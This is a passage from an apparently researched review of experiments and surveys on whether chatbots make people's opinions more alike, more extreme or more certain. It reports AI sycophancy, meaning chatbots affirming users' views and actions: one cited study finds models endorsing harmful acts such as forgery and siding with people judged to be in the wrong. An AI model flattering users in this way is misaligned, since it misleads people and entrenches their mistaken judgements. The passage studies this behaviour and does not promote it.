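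A chatbot that concedes during a debate may help explain why the discussions in *DeliberationBench* didn't bring people's opinions closer together. A firm opponent pulls people on both sides towards the middle, but one that keeps conceding has less and less effect, which would account for an unchanged spread of opinion. For opinions to move further apart, people would have to come away with stronger reasons for their own side, or the chatbot would have to argue for a more extreme version of their view. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to track the chatbot's position throughout the conversation, because relying on its opening instructions alone would overstate how much disagreement the user met.

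## Experiments on how sure people are afterwards

A user who talks a chatbot out of its position may keep the same opinion but feel surer of it. People's ratings of a policy wouldn't show this, so some researchers also ask people how certain they are. Their experiments mostly suggest that a chatbot that challenges people's political views makes them less certain. The results conflict on whether a chatbot that supports people's views makes them more certain.

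### Chatbots told to agree or disagree

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes how they worked. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty, had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The researchers divided them among four versions of the chatbot:

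- The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the person's view.
- The disagreeable chatbot had instructions to question the person's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- The unprompted chatbot had no special instructions.
- The control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

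Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group.

The effect of disagreement on certainty is less well documented. Rathje and colleagues state in their abstract that disagreement lowered certainty, and Hedrih reports the same, but Iyer gives a figure only for extremity. The finding holds, though the size of the drop is unclear. Other researchers have since found similar drops.

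These effects are small, but they move people's opinions further apart. Suppose half of a population rates a policy 20 out of 100 and the other half rates it 80. If everyone moves 2.68 points away from the midpoint, the average stays at 50, but the gap between the two halves grows from 60 to 65.4 points and the standard deviation rises from 30 to 32.7.

However, the chatbot was sycophantic because the researchers instructed it to be. They had expected the unprompted GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. The experiments therefore show what a chatbot could do if a company or a user made it more agreeable, but they provide little evidence that GPT-4o was already doing this on political subjects.

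### One-sided facts and validation

A sycophantic chatbot can both praise users for their views and give them facts that support those views. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the two. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots provided facts, while others only validated or disagreed. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and left out the unprompted condition.

When the chatbot provided facts, people who used the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who used the disagreeable version. Without facts, the two groups did not differ in extremity. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

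This fits the number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which the choice of examples seemed to matter more than flattery. It also means that a less flattering chatbot could still entrench opinions through the facts it selects, even if they are all true. But the result doesn't show that validation has no effect on attitudes. If the researchers divided participants evenly among the four chatbots and the control group, each group had only about 240 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

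### An experiment in which certainty only fell

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* seems to contradict half of these findings. In its experiment, 1,968 participants discussed subjects such as housing, immigration and economic policy with GPT-4. The researchers instructed the model to strengthen a person's stated view, weaken it or talk about something non-political. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the model could strengthen attitudes.

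*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, a conference abstract by Sevi and Mekik, appears to describe the same experiment. They report a loss of confidence of about 4 percentage points. They measured it immediately after three rounds of conversation and again 10 to 21 days later, and 1,293 people took part in both waves. If all 1,968 people were in the first wave, about a third did not return, so the evidence for a lasting effect comes from those who did.

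In their abstract, Sevi and Mekik are also more cautious about strengthening. They write that GPT-4 reduced confidence "more reliably" than it increased it, which leaves room for a small increase. If the 1,968 people were divided evenly among three groups, and their confidence had a standard deviation of 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the experiment would detect a true increase of 4 points about 80% of the time, but an increase of 2 points only about 30% of the time. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a small increase by chance, but it would have been less likely to miss one as large as Rathje and colleagues found.

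Both teams measured certainty straight after the conversation, so timing can't explain why their results conflict. The loss of confidence lasted for weeks, but it is unclear how long the increase that Rathje and colleagues found would last.

Differences between the control groups might explain more. Rathje and colleagues' control group talked about pets, and the longer account of the GPT-4 experiment also mentions a non-political conversation. But the conference abstract describes a chatbot that engaged "neutrally" with participants' views. If people in that group discussed their own opinions, the discussion alone could have made them surer. Comparing the other groups with them would then make any strengthening effect look too small and the weakening effect look too large.

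The instructions and the model may matter too. Rathje and colleagues told their chatbot to validate users, while the GPT-4 chatbot was told to strengthen people's views. The second instruction sounds more likely to produce supporting arguments, so it should have made the GPT-4 chatbot more effective. But if Rathje and colleagues are right, the effect depends on how many one-sided facts people receive. GPT-4 is the older model, and it may have supplied few persuasive facts in three rounds.

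The topics also differed. Most Americans have heard the standard arguments about abortion and gun control many times. Their views may be less firm on housing or the economy, where circumstances keep changing, and a longer discussion could make such a subject seem more complicated than they had thought. A lack of room at the top of the scale seems a less promising explanation, because people are probably surer about abortion than about housing policy, which should have left less room for certainty to rise in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

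Finally, the two teams may have measured different things. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which reports an experiment with 304 people, distinguishes users who reverse their stance from those who only become more or less sure of it. A person who goes from being 70% sure that a policy is good to 70% sure that it is bad has changed sides without becoming less certain. Rathje and colleagues recorded agreement and certainty separately. If the other team asked how confident people were in the view they had originally stated, someone who changed sides would count as having lost confidence.

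Nobody has varied these features within one experiment, so the cause remains unknown. The most useful test would have an old model and a new one each give the same people the same number of facts supporting their views, and compare both conversations with one about pets.

Some other evidence suggests that supportive chatbots can strengthen political attitudes. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which voters talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People whose chatbot favoured their own candidate became stronger supporters. The experiment measured support for the candidates, which is closer to how extreme people's views are than to how sure they are of them. Still, the result makes it unlikely that chatbots are generally unable to strengthen attitudes.

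The evidence that being challenged makes people less certain is more consistent. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with GPT-5.4-mini. They either gave the model no special instructions or told it to be mildly sycophantic, to be strongly sycophantic or to put accuracy before agreement. The accuracy-first chatbot was also told to stay respectful, judge claims on their merits and disagree when appropriate. People who used it were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the model without special instructions.

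### Being in the right in a personal quarrel

Outside politics, the effects of an agreeable chatbot look larger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for advice, on which the models' rate of endorsement was 48% above that of people, who endorsed the user's action 39% of the time.
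- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of these.

In summary, Cheng and colleagues say that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. If so, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of requests for advice, more than twice as often as people did.

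The rate is zero because of how the researchers selected the posts, so it doesn't measure how people generally judge quarrels. Forum users can also be harsh. But the models endorsed forgery, which suggests that they were often too agreeable by any standard.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Everyone rated how strongly they felt they were "in the right" and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

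| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling in the right | Decrease in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.07 points (62%) | 1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | 1.55 points (43%) | 1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | 1.03 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

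The live conversation is the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effect. Judging from its figures, the average rating was about 4.1 with the non-sycophantic chatbot and 5.2 with the sycophantic one. In the imagined conflicts, neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source (a person or an AI) made a significant difference. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

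All three experiments compare sycophantic advice with non-sycophantic advice, and none includes people who received no advice. As *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* points out, the results therefore don't show how consulting an AI compares with deciding alone. Perhaps the agreeable chatbot made people feel more justified, or the other one made them feel less so. In the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, disagreement accounted for nearly half of the difference in extremity between users of the two chatbots, and it may also explain part of the difference here.

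The findings probably apply only partly to politics. A chatbot asked about a quarrel usually gets only one person's account and can't check it. If it says the user was right, that is new information for someone who was unsure. Political opinions rest on years of news, conversation and party loyalty, so one more expression of approval adds little, which may be why validation without facts had no detectable effect on extremity. Companies also train their chatbots to be balanced about politics, while few users would want a chatbot to show equal sympathy for both sides of their own quarrel.

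The measures also differ, because feeling "in the right" combines a judgement about one's conduct with certainty about that judgement. Someone who moves from 4 to 5 may have changed their mind about who was to blame, rather than become surer of the same opinion. The closest political parallel is a dispute in which each side describes events to its own chatbot. Both sides could end up feeling more justified and less willing to compromise, even if neither changed its position on the policy.

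### Closer together and more certain

Only one of these experiments uses a group without a chatbot as a baseline for both how opposing groups moved and how confident people were. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from a set of 30. The tasks included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and stating support for a public policy. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no conversation, and finally made their decision.

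The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Even so, it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a conversation. The two sides moved closer on 10 of the 30 tasks and further apart on one, counting only changes that were at least marginally significant.

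The participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, which shows that people can become surer and more alike at the same time. The three outcomes set out at the beginning did not include this combination, because they paired greater certainty with unchanged opinions.

Some of the extra confidence was justified, because accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. But the people in the number-puzzle experiment grew more confident in guesses that were mostly wrong. A rise in certainty alone therefore does not show that a chatbot has misled anyone.

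Making the chatbot more sycophantic raised its bias towards supporting arguments from 29 to 59 percentage points. People with opposite leanings converged less than they did with the ordinary chatbot, but they did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no conversation ($p = 0.34$).

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users know chatbots tend to agree with them and partly allow for it. By contrast, the ideal Bayesian in Batista and Griffiths' theory treats a chatbot's examples as independent evidence. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, as one would expect if they had learned to discount its flattery. People also converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more objective facts.

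That may reconcile the result with the political experiments. In both cases, the effect seems to depend on what information users receive. A chatbot that agrees with users but mentions what they have overlooked can bring opposing groups closer together, while one that gives only supporting facts can move them further apart. People also had more to learn about an unfamiliar investment task than about abortion.

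Even this experiment measures only part of what matters for diversity of opinion. The distance between two groups can shrink while disagreement within each group grows, and most of the tasks weren't political. Rathje and colleagues measured certainty about political opinions, but they reported how extreme the opinions were rather than how spread out they were. Extremity indicates spread well when the two sides are balanced around the midpoint, but less well when most people are on the same side. Nobody seems to have reported the standard deviation of political opinions and certainty together, before and after a conversation, with a control group that used no chatbot.

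A researcher who measures people's opinions but not how sure they are could mistake entrenchment for no effect. Suppose half of a population rates a policy 8 out of 10, the other half rates it 2, and agreeable chatbots make everyone surer without changing these ratings. If surer people then give less weight to what they read, the two halves will converge more slowly in later conversations. Under the averaging rule, seven answers that each move people a tenth of the way would cut the standard deviation of the ratings from 3 to about 1.4. If greater certainty reduced each movement to a twentieth, the standard deviation would fall only to about 2.1. This example assumes that surer people move less, which the experiments have not tested over repeated conversations.

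### When people choose their own chatbot

Experiments assign people chatbots they might not have picked themselves. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to interact with them. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so a user looking for an impartial source could end up with one that tells them what they already think.

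Song (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, likewise found that people trusted a chatbot less when it opposed their views. People who had talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views expressed more agreement in the online discussion that followed, and did not become more combative. A chatbot that makes people surer of an opinion does not necessarily make them less willing to get along with people who disagree.

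People can prefer an agreeable chatbot even when they feel they learn less from it. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. People reacted to the default chatbot much as they did to the validating one.

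This preference could change the overall effect on certainty. Suppose an agreeable chatbot raises certainty by 4 points and a challenging one lowers it by 4, roughly the figures from the political experiments. If researchers assign half of the participants to each, average certainty doesn't change. If 80% of people choose the agreeable chatbot, the rest choose the challenging one, and the effects stay the same, average certainty rises by 2.4 points. Average opinion could stay the same if supporters and opponents of a policy choose the agreeable chatbot at the same rate.

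But people seem to want only so much agreement. Naveed and Fain's participants found the accuracy-first chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the model without special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made their chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable, and perhaps reduced people's willingness to use it again ($p < 0.10$). They also sent opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time.

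People may therefore avoid chatbots that challenge them more than they seek out ever more flattering ones. If so, they would lose certainty about their political opinions less often in everyday use than in experiments. Any gain in certainty would depend on how one-sided the facts are in the answers of the chatbots they keep using.

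## Surveys and records from everyday use

In an experiment, every participant talks to the chatbot the researchers provide. Outside experiments, chatbots can change the spread of opinion in a population only if enough people ask them about politics.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October, shortly before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections.

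Other polls from 2026 mostly produced higher figures. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked* (Haner, 2026) describes another Pew survey, this one about news. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) covers a poll of 1,000 adults. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) covers a Change Research poll of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters. *voters are using ai to fact check* reports a poll conducted with the Rainey Center, a think tank.

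| What people said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% | Van Green |
| They had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% | *voters are using ai to fact check* |
| They planned to seek political information from chatbots | 15% | *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* |
| They got news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | Haner |
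| They got news from chatbots, even if rarely | 35% | Haner |
| They used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, however seldom | about 44% | Verasight |

Much of the range comes from differences in what counted as a yes. Someone who asked a chatbot about tariffs in March wouldn't be counted in the 8%. The two highest figures count everyone who didn't answer "never", so they include people who do it very occasionally.

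Wording can't explain everything, though. The Rainey Center's question covered any AI tool at any time, yet only 9% said yes. The pollsters recruited people in different ways, and respondents may disagree about what counts as using AI. Someone who reads the AI summary above Google's search results may not think of it as a chatbot, and Change Research expected far more voters to see election information in those summaries.

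Few Americans get news from chatbots, but the share is growing. In 2025, 9% did so at least sometimes, according to Haner, and only 1% prefer chatbots to other sources of news. According to AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), the share using chatbots for news rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Many more people could come across politics while asking about something else, since about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, even an assistant instructed to bring up basic income mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations.

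The effect on diversity depends a good deal on which figure is right. Suppose again that opinions have a standard deviation of 2.5 and that each user moves a tenth of the way towards the same answer, which matches the population's average. If everyone used the chatbot, the standard deviation would fall to 2.25. If 44% did, and their opinions were as varied as everyone else's, it would fall to 2.39, and if 8% did, to 2.48.

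The effect on particular contests could be larger. Several voters said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that they relied on chatbots for minor offices, which get little news coverage. People seldom have firm opinions about those candidates, so one chatbot answer might decide how someone votes. Of the 427 people in Pew's survey who used chatbots for election information, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is about 3% of all U.S. adults.

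### What chatbots replace

In a British survey, the same people reported different levels of chatbot use for political information depending on the question. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% said they had used them to research current affairs or political issues before the election, which is 13% of all eligible voters. But when the team asked where people had got political information in the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

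*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, where most of the team works, describes the 13% as people seeking information directly relevant to their electoral choice. That seems too strong, because the survey category was "UK current affairs or political issues" and some of them may just have been following the news.

Without a chatbot, these people would probably have looked elsewhere, so the effect on their opinions depends on how chatbots compare with the alternatives. Luettgau and colleagues tested this with 1,147 people, who researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Before and after the research, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics. Research widened the difference in agreement between true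 and false statements by 0.26 points, and chatbots and search engines did about equally well.

The researchers conclude that chatbots inform people as effectively as search does, but their data don't quite establish that. They had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.05 points as negligible. The estimated difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. To show equivalence, the whole interval would have to lie within the negligible range, but it extends beyond it on both sides, so chatbots could still be somewhat better or worse than search.

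Doing research also moved people's own political views. Their agreement with progressive statements rose by 0.23 points relative to their agreement with conservative ones, and again it made little difference whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. If that holds more widely, people who switch from searching to chatting may end up with much the same opinions as they would have formed by searching. A study that compared chatbot users only with people who did no research would make the whole shift look like an effect of the chatbot.

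In a further trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o had no more effect when the team told it to be sycophantic or persuasive than when it had its default instructions. In other experiments, by contrast, instructed chatbots had stronger effects. People in this trial were researching factual claims, which may have left less room for one-sided argument. The team didn't ask how certain people were, and it counted a move across the midpoint of the scale as a change in "extremism", although such a move is a change of side. The trials therefore can't show whether opinions became more spread out.

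### Who uses which chatbot

Chatbots with different political leanings can keep their users' opinions apart only if people tend to use the ones that match their own politics. Burn-Murdoch's analysis in the *Financial Times* drew on polling about which chatbots each party's supporters use. The effect on opinion depends on how much chatbot use differs between the parties' supporters.

Suppose there are two chatbots, and one gives answers $D$ points closer to the Republican end of a scale. The parties' supporters start $G$ points apart, and everyone moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the answer they read. If the share of Republicans who use the more conservative chatbot exceeds the share of Democrats who do by $s$, the partisan gap becomes

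$$(1-a)G + asD$$

Suppose the parties start 4 points apart, the two chatbots' answers are 2 points apart, and users move a tenth of the way toward their chatbot's answer. With no sorting, the gap between the parties shrinks to 3.6 points. If 40% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats use the more conservative chatbot, it shrinks to 3.64, and with complete sorting it still shrinks to 3.8. The gap would grow only if $sD$ were larger than $G$, which would require the chatbots' answers to be further apart than the parties are.

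Sorting is probably far from complete. Most use is still concentrated in a few systems such as ChatGPT, according to *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026). If 70% of each party's supporters used ChatGPT, for example, $s$ could not exceed 0.3. In the British survey, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information thought the chatbots were politically neutral, which gives them little reason to choose one by its politics. But participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased, so some users could sort themselves without meaning to.

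Users can also shape a chatbot's answers by telling it what they believe. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. When he was unsure whether to explain his principles, ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could help him investigate candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson then told it that he usually votes for Republicans outside the Make America Great Again movement, and later that he is on the left on immigration. A voter with the opposite criteria would get a different comparison from the same model.

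Users who want help choosing a candidate often have to state their politics outright, as Johnson did. The tiny shift that CITP measured in people's own accounts doesn't include the effect of doing so. It is unclear how far this effect separates voters, because advice that matches someone's stated values may only help them find the candidate they would have chosen anyway.

### People who say they feel more certain

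Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and many people elsewhere say AI has made them more certain of their views. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* summarises seven rounds of surveys in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 44.5% felt more certain about their beliefs after interacting with AI, while 4.8% felt less certain. It also reports that AI was a third as likely as social media to cause doubt, which implies that about 14% said social media had made them less certain.

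Sample size isn't the main difficulty. If the question appeared in only one round, perhaps 900 people answered it, which is still enough to show that far more people reported a rise than a fall. But the percentages don't show how large the changes were. If everyone who reported a change had moved by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, average certainty would have risen by

$$0.445 \times 10 - 0.048 \times 10 \approx 4.0$$

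points, almost the same as the rise with the sycophantic chatbot in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. If each had moved by 2 points, the average rise would be only 0.8.

These survey answers also cannot show that AI caused the change. People often feel surer after reading about a subject, whatever they read, and the surveys had no comparison group that did the same research without AI. Someone who is already becoming convinced of an idea may also ask a chatbot about it more often. People can also misjudge what has influenced them, as the autocomplete experiments showed.

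"Beliefs" may also include much more than politics. Someone who asks which of two medicines is safe to take with alcohol and gets a correct answer has good reason to feel more certain. In the British trial, people who used chatbots came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, so some of the reported certainty is probably justified.

The comparison with social media has a similar problem. People usually ask a chatbot their own questions, whereas social media shows them opponents' posts they never asked for. The rarity of doubt does fit the number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths, in which an ordinary chatbot mostly failed to show people examples that would have made them question a wrong guess. Batista told NPR that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". That is a plausible reading of the survey, but the evidence for it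 comes from the experiment.

### Similar wording and similar opinions

People who never ask a chatbot about politics may still use one to write or work through a problem. Sourati and colleagues argue, in an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, that this use makes people's writing, perspectives and reasoning more alike.

They describe a loop. Models learn common patterns best and underrepresent rare ones, and post-training often narrows their output further. People who draft or revise with a model adopt some of its patterns. Other people then read the resulting text, and developers train later models on it.

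The evidence about style is the strongest. In an earlier study by Sourati's team, language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays. Polishing made the texts more alike in complexity and made an author's politics, personality, gender or age harder to predict from them. For example, people who are more open to new experiences tend to use more long words, but polishing weakened that link. Other researchers had models write college admission essays, which closely resembled one another in wording and meaning. Raising the temperature or asking the model to write as different people didn't solve the problem.

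In experiments on creative writing, people who had help from ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people without it, but their ideas were more similar to other participants' ideas. The dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* lacked this comparison with unaided people.

None of this requires anyone to change their mind about a policy. If a supporter and an opponent of rent control both ask a chatbot to polish their letters to a newspaper, the letters may share a structure, a tone and much of their vocabulary even though the writers still take opposite positions. When polishing makes a writer's politics harder to guess, the model may have removed only stylistic clues, or it may also have softened the argument. We can't tell which from the drop in predictability alone.

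Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that wording and opinion can change together. In one experiment, people wrote about social media with a model that researchers had set up to favour one side. Their texts tended to mirror the model's stance, and a later survey found that their opinions had shifted towards it. But as with biased autocomplete, this shift doesn't show that people's opinions became more alike. The experiment also used a deliberately biased model, whereas the concern about style applies to any model that many people share.

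They also report that GPT-3.5's answers to questionnaires about values varied much less over 1,000 runs than people's answers did. This is unsurprising, because running one model 1,000 times is more like asking one person 1,000 times than asking many people. The lack of variety would reduce diversity of opinion only if people adopted the model's answers, and most experiments with ordinary chatbots found that people's opinions changed little.

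People's reasons may converge even if their positions don't. If a chatbot gives every supporter of rent control the same three arguments and every opponent another three, each side could lose some of its variety of arguments without any change in the standard deviation of ratings. Sourati and colleagues point to research in which groups whose members reasoned differently outperformed groups of the ablest individuals, so this loss could matter.

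People increasingly use language models to answer open-ended survey questions about their own beliefs, according to Sourati and colleagues. A researcher who measures diversity from those written answers could make the opposite error and find a steep fall in a population whose opinions haven't changed. Numerical ratings are safer, although respondents could let a model choose those too.

### Following opinion over time

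The surveys above measure how many people use chatbots, or what users say about the effects. None follows the same people over time to see whether those who start using chatbots end up with more similar opinions. Sourati and colleagues say there is also a lack of long-term studies on how relying on models affects memory and reasoning.

Comparing national trends is a poor substitute, as AP-NORC figures show. Between 2024 and 2026, the use of chatbots for news nearly doubled. Over the same period, the share of people with high trust in federal agencies fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats and rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans. The obvious explanation for the gap between the parties shrinking from 46 points to 8 is that a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one, but someone who looked only at the two trends might conclude that chatbots had brought the parties together.

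A real effect could also be too small for ordinary polls to detect. If opinions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a random sample of $n$ people estimates $\sigma$ with a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$. For $\sigma = 2.5$ and a survey as large as Pew's, the standard error is 0.024. In the earlier example, where 8% of people used a chatbot once, the standard deviation fell by less than that, from 2.50 to 2.48. Pollsters would need about 135,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

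Researchers could use far fewer people if they questioned the same panel repeatedly, because they could compare each person's opinions before and after that person took up a chatbot. They would need to record people's opinions and how certain they were of them, as well as which chatbot they used and what they asked it about. But people who take up chatbots differ from those who don't. In Pew's election survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. If younger people's opinions were changing for other reasons, researchers who simply compared users with non-users would attribute some of that change to chatbots. They could reduce this problem by offering free chatbot access to a random half of the panel.
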